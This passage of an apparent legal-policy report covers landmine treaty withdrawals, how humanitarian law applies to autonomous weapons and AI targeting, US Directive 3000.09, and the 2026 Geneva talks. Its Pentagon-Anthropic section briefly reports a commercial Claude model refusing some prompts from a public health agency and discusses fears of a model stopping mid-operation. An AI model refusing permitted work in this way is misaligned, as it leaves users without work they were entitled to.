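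The same memorandum keeps the rules of the amended protocol. American forces may use only mines that self-destruct within 30 days and have a back-up deactivation feature, and they must record minefields and warn civilians where circumstances permit. The treaty that campaigners dismissed as too weak therefore still binds the United States, while the limits closest to the stronger treaty lasted only as long as presidents wanted them. But a binding treaty does not guarantee good conduct. Russia has also joined the amended protocol, and FCNL quotes a Ukrainian whose farm was hit by scattered mines that went off about every 50 minutes into the following night.

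In March 2026, during the war with Iran, photographs showed what experts identified as American anti-vehicle mines near villages outside Shiraz. US Central Command declined to comment, according to CBS News. The Mine Ban Treaty does not cover anti-vehicle mines, but the Gator system that scatters this type normally carries antipersonnel mines as well, a combination that the United States tried to exempt in Oslo. Human Rights Watch's *US use of air-dropped landmine systems in Iran* (2026) asks the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, whether the aircraft dropped both kinds.

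Countries outside the cluster convention have adopted its language more readily than its rules. In March 2026 the American admiral in charge of operations in the Middle East condemned Iran's cluster munitions as "inherently indiscriminate", as Human Rights Watch (2026) reported. Three months earlier the United States had voted for the first time against the UN General Assembly's annual resolution supporting the convention, and Russia cast the only other vote against it. In August the State Department told Congress of a plan to send Ukraine nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Turkey. One of the companies involved is in Bulgaria, a member of the convention.

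### The withdrawals

Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions on 6 March 2025, the first state to do so. It had no cluster munitions, but its government argued that it should not rule out a weapon that Russia was using nearby. Estonia, Latvia, Poland and Finland had never joined.

On 18 March the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty as well. They wanted "flexibility and freedom of choice" in defending NATO's eastern border, according to a Human Rights Watch statement on ReliefWeb. Finland's government announced the same intention in April. All five parliaments approved. The Baltic withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February, according to Handicap International's *Faktenblatt Landminen* (2025).

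Finland and Poland, which both joined in 2012, had each destroyed about a million mines, and Poland did most of this before it ratified. Finland, Poland and Lithuania now plan to manufacture new mines, and Poland has spoken of needing a million for its borders with Russia and Belarus. The *Landmine Monitor* did not find any of the five governments using mines in the past year.

Those who favour leaving the treaty point out that Russia has not signed it, has a far larger army and has mined Ukraine on an enormous scale. They argue that a small country with a long border and few troops needs obstacles to delay an attacker until allies arrive. Treaty supporters reply that antipersonnel mines add little to other defences and mainly endanger a country's own farmers and returning refugees. Human Rights Watch also pointed out that these mines are too old to count as the "new weapons systems" the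 ministers wanted.

The argument about military value is the weakest part of the supporters' case. In 2023 Russian minefields did much to stop Ukraine's counter-offensive, and antipersonnel mines among the anti-tank mines made clearing a path slower and deadlier for engineers. Drones and artillery also covered those fields, so nobody can say how much the antipersonnel mines contributed. The supporters' argument about harm to civilians is stronger. Ukraine's authorities reported in February 2026 that mines and unexploded ordnance might contaminate about 132,000 square kilometres, nearly a quarter of the country.

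Other members responded mildly, expressing "regret" at their December 2025 meeting. New Zealand, Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama complained that the text was too weak. Lebanon has since joined, so the treaty's membership has fallen by only four, to 162.

### Ukraine and the wartime clause

Ukraine's position is legally harder, because it is still a member. The treaty allows a state to withdraw on six months' notice, but if the state is at war when the notice expires, the withdrawal does not take effect until the war ends. In July 2025 Ukraine therefore told the UN that it was suspending the treaty's operation. Its foreign ministry argues that Russia's use of mines creates "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor".

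The treaty has no provision for suspension, and members declared in December that it "does not allow" one. Their reading is better, since a promise that applies "under any circumstances" covers an invasion. The general law of treaties would not help Ukraine much either. It normally lets a state suspend a treaty after another party's serious breach, but Russia is not a party, and the remedy excludes humanitarian provisions that protect people. Ukraine nevertheless kept using mines, and the members have neither expelled nor penalized it.

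The wartime clause was meant to stop governments from dropping the ban when they most wanted mines. It also gave Finland and other countries in the region a reason to leave early, since they could lawfully do so only while at peace. If they waited until Russia attacked, they would be bound, as Ukraine is, by a ban that Russia had never accepted.

A country with a heavily armed neighbour outside a treaty does not always leave it. Norway borders Russia and has stayed in both treaties, although its land border is short. Japan, which faces Russia, China and North Korea across the sea, has also stayed in both. The Mine Ban Treaty lost no member in its first 26 years, and Finland and Poland joined after Russia's 2008 war with Georgia. They changed their minds because Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a country in a similar position, and used mines effectively there.

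The drafters could have made the ban reciprocal, so that a member could use mines against an enemy that used them first. Many states had attached that condition to the Geneva Protocol on gas, and it might have kept Finland and Poland in the mine treaty. But a state that reserves the right to retaliate also keeps the weapons to do so, as the major powers did with gas. Under a reciprocal ban, members would probably not have destroyed 55 million mines, and Ukraine and Russia would still be laying them.

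## Existing law applied to autonomous weapons and AI targeting

A soldier who lays a mine does not choose who sets it off, and treaties specifically regulate or ban mines. Autonomous weapons also strike without anyone choosing the victim at that moment, but they can fly, search and sort what they find, and no treaty deals specifically with them. Armies that use them have to work from the general rules of IHL. The states in the Geneva expert group agree that those rules apply and that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines" (quoted in Bruun and colleagues), but they agree on much less about what the rules require.

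### Distinction and the soldier who gives up

The rule of distinction is easiest to apply to objects that only armed forces own. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition in service since the 1990s, attacks sources of radar signals. If only military radars transmit in the area, the operator has good reason to expect a lawful target. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) classifies such objects, along with tanks, missiles and warships, as military objectives "by nature". It contrasts them with a civilian bus that temporarily carries troops. The bus is a lawful target only while it carries them, and a weapon sent to destroy it may arrive after it has returned to civilian use.

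Human targets are harder to judge, because a fighter can gain protection in seconds. Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on anyone the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as out of the fight. That includes soldiers who are incapacitated by wounds or who clearly show an intention to surrender, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape.

Human crews have struggled with this rule too. According to a US military log that WikiLeaks published, two men in Iraq tried to surrender to an Apache helicopter in February 2007. A military lawyer advised the crew that nobody can surrender to an aircraft, and the crew killed them. The protocol contains no such exception. In May 2023 a Russian soldier near Bakhmut used hand signals to plead with the pilots of a Ukrainian drone, who dropped him a note and led him to their lines. To accept such a surrender, software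 would have to recognise an improvised gesture from a man in enemy uniform and let it override everything else that marked him as a target.

The law clearly forbids attacking a soldier who surrenders, but it does not specify how reliably a weapon must recognise surrender before an army may launch it, just as it sets no acceptable error rate for targeting vehicles. Additional Protocol I also requires anyone whose status is in doubt to be treated as a civilian. A program's 90 per cent confidence that someone is a combatant still leaves some doubt, and no treaty defines how much doubt triggers this rule. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not create a significant risk of violations. It cites the ban on giving "no quarter", which means fighting on the basis that nobody will survive. An army that uses weapons unable to recognise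 surrender comes close to fighting that way, even if its commanders do not intend to.

### Proportionality and the number of judgements

Additional Protocol I requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. When a pilot bombs a bridge, an officer makes that comparison shortly before the strike. An autonomous weapon may strike hours after an officer launches it. By then the enemy column may have crossed the bridge, so that destroying the bridge gains little, and a market may have opened beside it.

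How often somebody must make the comparison depends on what counts as one attack. If an officer launches twenty drones against a tank column in open country, the mission looks like a single attack, and one judgement at launch can cover it. Britain, Germany and other states backed this approach when they joined the protocol, declaring that they assess military advantage from an attack as a whole. But if the same drones hunt separate vehicles across a city, the protocol's ban on treating several distinct targets in a town as one points towards a judgement for each vehicle.

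Software could do part of the weighing of civilian harm against military advantage. Armed forces have long used programs that estimate how many civilians a bomb will kill. Military advantage is harder for software to assess because it depends on the commander's plan, and lawyers have never agreed on how many civilian deaths a given advantage justifies. A commander could set a limit in advance, such as forbidding drones to strike a truck with more than two bystanders nearby. That is still a human judgement, but it is made once for every truck the drones might meet, so it is lawful only if the limit is reasonable for the least important truck.

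### Precautions and how long an authorisation lasts

How well an attacker can verify a target depends partly on how long the authorisation to strike lasts. If a commander releases a radar-hunting munition over ten square kilometres at three in the morning, for twenty minutes, using reconnaissance from the previous hour, the commander knows roughly what is there. If the authorisation runs for two days, refugees may enter the area, and the reconnaissance becomes less reliable with every hour. IHL sets no time limit, and the acceptable duration depends on the area, so an hour may be too long over a busy road while a day may be acceptable over empty sea.

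An attacker must also cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or the harm would be excessive, and this duty is equally open to interpretation. A commander might argue that nothing "becomes apparent" if nobody is watching, and that artillery shells can't be recalled either. But an army that could have used a weapon with a live video link, and chose one that nobody could watch or stop, may already have failed to take feasible precautions. This reply is convincing only where the link would have worked. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts such links, which is a main reason both armies are interested in autonomy.

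The rule is clearer for decision-support software. An officer who has twenty minutes to check a proposed target but spends only twenty seconds has not done everything feasible. If software produces targets faster than staff can check them, a commander who demands that pace can hardly use lack of time as an excuse.

### Responsibility for strikes nobody foresaw

Under Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do, including launching an autonomous weapon. But proportionality depends on the harm expected from an attack, so if a well-tested munition destroys an ambulance because of an error nobody could have predicted, the state can argue that it broke no rule and owes nothing. Its responsibility is much clearer if the army skipped the tests or used the weapon outside the conditions its reviewers had approved.

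Criminal responsibility is narrower still. The International Criminal Court can convict someone who intentionally directs an attack at civilians, or who launches one knowing that the harm will be clearly excessive. A commander who honestly expected the munition to hit tanks did neither. Commanders can also be held responsible for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but a machine cannot commit a crime. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that the systems' opacity and unpredictability would make it difficult to hold operators or developers accountable.

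The gap in criminal responsibility exists for ordinary weapons too. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed at least 42 people. The military disciplined sixteen of its members but prosecuted nobody, because its investigators concluded that the crew had not known the building was a hospital. The investigators could reconstruct who had misunderstood what, but when a neural network makes a mistake, there may be no human misunderstanding to find. Prosecutors could treat a commander's decision to knowingly launch an unpredictable weapon as recklessness. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but the International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge.

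### Does the law already require human judgement over each attack?

No treaty explicitly requires a person to exercise judgement over each attack. Bruun and colleagues report that in the 2025 talks, Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC argued that IHL implicitly requires human judgement and control. The United States replied that these are useful guidance on how to comply with IHL but not an existing legal duty.

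The argument for an implicit requirement starts from the undisputed premise that the legal duties in an attack fall on people. The Pentagon's law of war manual says that the rules impose obligations on persons, not weapons.

The next step in the argument is that these duties require judgements about what is excessive, doubtful or feasible, which depend on the circumstances of the strike. Governments agree on this too, but they differ on how close to the strike the judgement must be made.

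The next claim is that only a person can make these judgements. Supporters say that deciding how many deaths are excessive is a moral choice for which someone must answer, however well a program counts bystanders. Opponents say that IHL requires results a reasonable commander would accept, so using software that reliably achieved them would be lawful. The protocol's wording favours the supporters because it assigns the decision to people rather than only describing an acceptable outcome, though a person's decision to launch the weapon might satisfy that wording.

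The outcome therefore depends on whether the judgement must concern each strike or may cover a whole mission. Mines are the main difficulty for the view that each strike needs its own judgement. A state outside the Mine Ban Treaty may lay antipersonnel mines under the 1996 protocol, and nobody judges the situation when one explodes. If IHL had always required a human judgement over each strike, the protocol would be regulating something already illegal. One reply is that a mine stays where a soldier put it, while an autonomous weapon searches for its victims. Another is that states had to require fences, markings and self-destruct mechanisms because the general rules had protected civilians so badly. That is true, but it suggests that strict limits on unattended weapons come from new rules rather than from the general ones.

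Subsequent practice does not fill the gap because, under the Vienna Convention, it would have to show that the parties agree. Besides the American objection, India and Israel have questioned whether the proposed wording would require control throughout design, deployment and use. Existing law is better read as requiring a person to know enough about the weapon, the place and the period of use to judge the likely effects before launching it. That would forbid an army to release a weapon with no idea what it might strike. The ICRC likewise holds that a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit follows from the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. Existing law probably does not require anyone to approve each strike.

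Some supporters fall back on the Martens clause. In 2018 Human Rights Watch argued that a machine cannot feel compassion or respect human dignity, so letting one decide to kill violates the principles of humanity. It also argued that opinion polls and protests by scientists show that the public conscience condemns such weapons. An Ipsos poll that year found 61 per cent of respondents in 26 countries opposed to them. But polls are shaky evidence. The political scientist Michael Horowitz found in 2016 that Americans' opposition fell when they were told that the weapons could protect their own troops. It is also hard to explain why death from an autonomous drone violates dignity more than death from a shell fired blindly at a map square. On the narrower readings that most powerful states accept, the clause cannot ban a weapon by itself, but it can support a strict reading of unclear rules, such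 as the one on doubt.

### Adapting the old rules or adding new ones

Anderson, Reisner and Waxman, whose 2014 article described the limits armies place on Phalanx and Patriot, argue that the law can adapt. They say weapons become autonomous gradually, as engineers hand one function after another to software, so treaty drafters would have no obvious place to draw a line. They expect states to develop shared standards through reviews, published policies and practice, and they warn that a ban could block weapons that harm fewer civilians than frightened or tired soldiers do. Charles Trumbull, an American government lawyer, similarly argues in *Autonomous Weapons* (2020) that existing principles can regulate these weapons if states work out how the principles apply to the people who use them.

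Human Rights Watch doubts that autonomous weapons can comply with the law at all. It says they would struggle to tell civilians from combatants because they cannot understand the subtle cues that reveal people's intentions, and that biased algorithms could disproportionately harm people of colour, women and people with disabilities. The claim about cues is a prediction about the limits of AI, and such predictions have often been wrong. The argument about bias also applies to human soldiers, and testers can measure and correct bias in software more easily than in a soldier, if the army allows it.

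The ICRC's case is stronger because it does not depend on claims about what software will never do. Its position, set out in a December 2025 paper that its 2026 working paper draws on, is that states should add new prohibitions and restrictions to existing IHL. One rule would ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by the presence of people or whose target profile represents people. Another would limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. The working paper adds that armed groups and criminals may acquire weapons designed to target people, and that police forces may adopt them, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort.

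Those who think existing law is enough can answer that the ICRC's proposed ban is too broad, because in a trench line that civilians left years ago, a weapon aimed at people endangers almost nobody but soldiers. This argument has some force regarding civilians, but it ignores wounded soldiers, who are common in trenches. The ICRC's proposal also implicitly concedes that IHL does not already outlaw every autonomous weapon aimed at people. If it did, the ICRC could simply ask states to apply it. Instead, the ICRC cites a significant risk of violations, which an army can dispute case by case.

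### Directive 3000.09

The United States has set out its reading of the law in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, a policy issued in 2012 and revised by the Biden administration in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), this means that a person must assess the surroundings and decide to use the weapon with appropriate care and within the law of war, but the weapon may then select and engage targets by itself. The directive is therefore consistent with the reading that one judgement can cover a mission.

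It also has practical requirements that IHL lacks. Testers must evaluate hardware and software, and trained operators must be able to understand the controls. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* adds that training and doctrine must teach commanders what the weapon can and cannot do in realistic conditions.

Certain autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials, but the deputy secretary can waive most of that review for urgent military need. Breaking Defense, a trade publication, quoted a Pentagon statement that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. Either no programme had met the criteria or the Pentagon had waived the review for those that did. The Pentagon has said little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

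Congress has only required the Pentagon to keep it informed. The Pentagon must report changes to the directive within 30 days and send a yearly report on lethal autonomous weapons until 2029. It must also report any waiver within 30 days, with its reasons and expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI legislation.

Human Rights Watch said that a Pentagon AI strategy in January 2026 had "apparently" removed the directive's human judgement requirement, but in April the Congressional Research Service still described it as in force. On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, notes that the memorandum also requires a review every year. The stated aim, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to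 rapid deployment". Gallego (2026), a Democrat from Arizona, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how he would protect troops and allies if a revision shortened testing or reduced human judgement.

A president can order all this because the directive is policy, like Ford's order on tear gas and Obama's rules on drone strikes. A state that regards human judgement as good practice rather than a legal requirement can change the practice without breaking what it sees as the law. Meanwhile, the armed forces are organising around the weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported in December on plans for a command that Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

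The directive's categories are also becoming outdated, and Tan (2026) argues for updating them in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. CSIS would go further and treat the chain of software that leads from detection to strike as a weapon system in its own right, which would include decision-support tools.

### Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

Israel has acknowledged using software to find targets in Gaza. In 2023 its army described Gospel, which identifies structures to strike, and a former chief of staff, Aviv Kochavi, said that in the 2021 fighting a machine had produced 100 targets a day, where officers used to produce 50 a year. The most serious allegations concern Lavender, which rates how likely people are to be militants. In April 2024 the Israeli magazines *+972* and *Local Call* cited six intelligence officers who said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000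 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the target was male, although they knew the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. They also said that the army allowed 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant targeted.

The army replied that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts must examine each target independently. It is therefore established that both systems exist, but the approval times and the error rate come from anonymous testimony. The *New York Times* later reported an order of 7 October 2023 that let officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike, which supports part of the account. If the account is accurate, existing law is enough to condemn the practice, because twenty seconds is too short for feasible verification and applying the same civilian allowance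 to every junior fighter involves no judgement about the individual target. A rule that merely required a human decision would not have helped, since human officers approved the names.

In Ukraine both sides use drones that keep flying towards a target after jamming cuts the pilot's link. The pilot has already chosen the target, so these are not autonomous weapons in the usual sense. Claims about drones that choose their own targets come from interested parties. In 2023 the Ukrainian developer of the Saker Scout told *New Scientist* that the drone had carried out attacks on targets it had chosen itself, on a small scale. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence said that Russia's V2U drone could search for and select targets on its own. Wreckage can show that a drone had a processor capable of this, but not whether a pilot controlled a particular strike, so outsiders can seldom tell which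 rule to apply.

During the 2026 war with Iran, the American military confirmed that it used advanced AI tools and said that people made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Whether this use was lawful depends on what those people checked and how often they rejected the tools' recommendations.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

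Contracts can also limit military AI. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's AI model Claude since 2024. The terms for the Pentagon's use always barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had no technical means to enforce these limits and could not directly see how the military used the model. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include the phrase "any lawful use".

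Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle and said they might be critical for national defence. He argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, given the harm a mistake could cause. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

The Pentagon held that the president and the military decide how to fight, within the law, and that no supplier may veto their decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, wrote that Anthropic's terms would constrain the department beyond what the law requires and that the company might disable or alter the model during an operation. He also said that Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call for permission whenever it needed an exception.

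On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could expose military systems to sabotage, and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Human Rights Watch noted that OpenAI, a competitor, accepted "any lawful use".

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and the wider bans as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought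 it reasonable to worry that an overly constrained model might stop working mid-operation. Lin's finding weakens the fear of deliberate sabotage, but a model could still refuse a request because of its training, as a commercial version of Claude did with some prompts from a public health agency in 2025. The Pentagon does, however, test models before it uses them.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree to a rehearing.

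The two rulings concerned procurement law and constitutional rights and did not settle whether IHL permits fully autonomous weapons. That question has practical consequences for every company that agrees to "any lawful use". If IHL requires a person to judge each attack, the phrase already excludes weapons that choose their own targets. If the American reading is right, the phrase allows them, and the remaining limits are the general rules of IHL, the Pentagon's own legal reviews and a directive that the president has ordered it to loosen. Anthropic could refuse to sell, but it could not make the Pentagon accept its limits. Lin noted that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI suppliers, so even a final victory in court would not put the two restrictions back into its contracts.

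## The attempt to write an instrument on autonomous weapons

A treaty could settle how much human judgement the law requires in an attack. States have met in Geneva since 2014 to discuss writing one. In November 2026 they agreed to draft an instrument by 2028, but they did not agree that it would be binding.

### Ten years of talks

The parties to the CCW held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and then created the GGE. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Two of the principles are that IHL applies fully to these weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. The United States helped draft the principles and has cited them since, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*.

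Other governments wanted binding rules. Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that a group of ten, including Argentina, the Philippines and Uruguay, proposed a new CCW protocol. The protocol would have banned fully autonomous weapons, autonomous weapons aimed at people, and any whose behaviour nobody could sufficiently predict or explain. The CCW's Review Conference, which meets every five years, ended in December 2021 without a mandate to negotiate.

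In May 2023 the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) agreed that states should limit the types of targets autonomous weapons engage and the duration and scope of their operations (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*). That November the parties asked the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). This wording let governments for and against a treaty work on the same document.

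Over the next three years the GGE met formally for 30 days under a Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch. Starting in late 2024, it worked from a draft, known as the rolling text, that the chair kept revising.

### What the draft would have added to the law

The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), dated 18 December, shows how far states had come before the final year. The wording was provisional because states had agreed that no part would be final until all of it was.

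Much of the text repeated existing law. IHL applies to every weapon, past, present and future, and imposes duties on people, not machines. Attacking civilians is illegal with any weapon, including an autonomous one, and so is using a weapon that cannot comply with IHL. The text also included a version of the Martens clause and the duty to review new weapons.

Other provisions made existing law more specific. One prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited". Additional Protocol I already bans weapons whose effects an attacker cannot limit, so this provision added the duty to foresee them. That duty matters for software because an army may be able to confine a drone to ten square kilometres without knowing what it will hit there. Another provision advised states to restrict what types of target a weapon can strike by itself, for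 how long, over what area and how many times. It set no figures, so a commander who authorised strikes over a city for two days would still have limited their area and duration.

A few provisions would have been new. States were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, except for a small number for training and countermeasures. The general principles of IHL restrict the use of weapons but do not limit possession in this way. The text also advised states to ensure that a weapon could not significantly change its own mission without human intervention. The weapon should have a means of deactivation or self-destruction, operate within a defined perimeter and attack only "military objects". Existing law, by contrast, allows attacks on any military objective, including a school that troops have occupied.

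Most of the specific or new provisions used "should". The firmer wording ("it is prohibited", "must") mostly appeared in rules that already bound states. The main exceptions were the ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects and the rule on making and transferring unlawful weapons, neither of which appeared in the final report.

### What the final report left out

The chair's drafts of June and July 2026 were stronger than the December text in requiring these weapons to be predictable, reliable and traceable. But the July draft no longer limited targets to military objects. The ICRC asked the experts to restore that limit, worded as a limit to military objectives by nature, and to add its proposed ban on weapons aimed at people, but they did neither.

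On 3 September, a day before the deadline, the chair circulated a revised draft without the paragraph on making and transferring unlawful weapons. According to the United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the deletion troubled Cuba, which said a majority had supported the paragraph. New Zealand regretted the deletion but was willing to accept the draft as a package. Norway called the draft a "razor-thin landing zone" and warned that it might not accept anything weaker.

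The experts weakened the text before adopting it by consensus in a session that ran past midnight on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on the changes. The adopted report no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The experts also dropped a requirement for people to review AI-selected targets, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays reporting by the *Washington Post*.

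Governments described further losses from the text at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to another transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Norway regretted the loss of the rule that a person must authorise material changes to a weapon's mission and targets, and Ireland regretted the loss of legal reviews of modified systems. Brazil objected that the report did not recognise the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit, a ban Brazil regards as existing law.

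| Provision | Relation to existing law | Outcome in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IHL applies, and responsibility stays with people | Repeats it | Kept |
| No use of weapons that cannot comply with IHL | Repeats it | Kept in weaker wording |
| No use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Makes it more specific | Dropped |
| Human judgement and control, with limits on targets, time and area | Makes it more specific | Principle kept, with only some of the measures |
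| Legal review after significant modifications | Makes it more specific | Dropped |
| No making or transfer of weapons that cannot comply with IHL | New | Dropped |
| Use only against military objects | New | Dropped by July |
| Ban on weapons that target people | New | Proposed by the ICRC, never included |

Brazil's objection points to a legal risk. If states delete a rule from a consensus text, a government may later cite the deletion as evidence that the rule never existed. Panama tried to prevent this by stating that nobody may interpret the report in a way that conflicts with existing obligations, particularly the ban on indiscriminate weapons.

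The experts did agree on a working definition, after failing to do so for a decade. It depends on what a weapon can do, although some delegations had wanted it to depend on the weapon's purpose or primary function. A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid the definition by advertising another main use, as campaigners feared landmine makers would do. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair said an exception for weapons sent against a "specific group of targets" applies if the attackers have identified the group themselves, for example a particular formation. On this reading, a weapon sent to find any tank in an area still counts as autonomous, because the software selects which objects to attack.

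Turkey also weakened the text hours before its adoption, when its delegate declared that the word "must" in the report only reflected duties that a state already had. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, so on this reading the passage on legal reviews gives it no new obligation. The delegate added that the references to control and human judgement create no standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant human control. The chair asked for further comments, and no other delegation spoke. The report is not binding, but it is the starting point for the next draft, and Turkey's objection to reading new duties into it is now on record.

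### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

By September, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. On 22 October, 50 states led by Ireland proposed that an expert group negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which cites the *Guardian*. France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Mexico joined the call, but Britain did not.

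The CCW's consensus rule meant that a majority could not start negotiations by itself. The rule favors governments that are content with existing law, because that law stays in place if the talks produce nothing. The GGE's mandate was also ending, so the majority risked losing the forum if it held out.

The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia delayed the first day by objecting to the agenda, and the United States then proposed five years of talks on non-binding guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Most states backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen wanted to finish within a year.

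*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and relied partly on delegates' reports from closed meetings. By Thursday evening every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. One alternative replaced "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", the words of the old mandate. On Friday the chair's screen showed a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law. Overnight, "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".

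At about two in the morning on 21 November, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three, both terms had been removed. Shortly before five, the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

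Under this mandate, states have two years, until 2028, to draft the instrument. The mandate does not specify whether the instrument will be binding or what it should prohibit. Any party could block a text during the drafting, and again when the parties decide at a later CCW meeting whether to adopt it as a protocol.

The change of verb probably matters less than the other losses, because diplomats have used "elaborate" for binding treaties before. In 2019, for example, the UN General Assembly created a committee to elaborate a convention on cybercrime. Russia's objection shows that it saw a difference, but a group that elaborates an instrument can still produce a treaty. But without the words "protocol" and "prohibitions and restrictions", supporters of a treaty cannot argue that the mandate commits anyone to one. They did gain something, because the old mandate covered only elements of an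 instrument and the new one covers the instrument itself.

ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome of the talks a "significant achievement" but also described it as a glass half full or half empty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding agreement in 2026.

### Why some governments resist

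Russia told the September preparatory meeting that IHL already applies fully to weapons with AI and that it saw no convincing argument for "preventive" bans. It said autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. It accepted that human control helps ensure compliance with IHL, but wanted each state to choose its own forms of control.

The United States has favoured guidelines over a treaty, arguing that IHL already provides a framework. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that the US position hardened during 2026 and that the country made formal diplomatic approaches to at least six others to win support. At the preparatory meeting, the US delegate praised the agreement on control and human judgement, and said the experts had needed more time to work out how particular rules of IHL apply and when an army must review a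 modified weapon. The United States proposed subgroups of legal and technical specialists, and voluntary exchanges in which states describe their own practice.

India warned against stigmatising an emerging technology and against rules that impede legitimate research. It said that states face different threats, and wanted the experts to continue discussing and comparing national practice. Turkey said the experts' work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. Le Poidevin's diplomatic sources said both countries supported the American position.

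Singapore called a binding treaty the "gold standard" and shared the aim, but argued that a premature treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons stayed outside it. It wanted more technical work before a decision.

China's position is harder to classify. In 2018 it called for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its definition covered only weapons that nobody could stop once started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so states would give up little by accepting the ban. In September 2026 its delegate supported the "continuous development" of rules within the CCW and asked for a mandate acceptable to all.

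### Why others want a treaty

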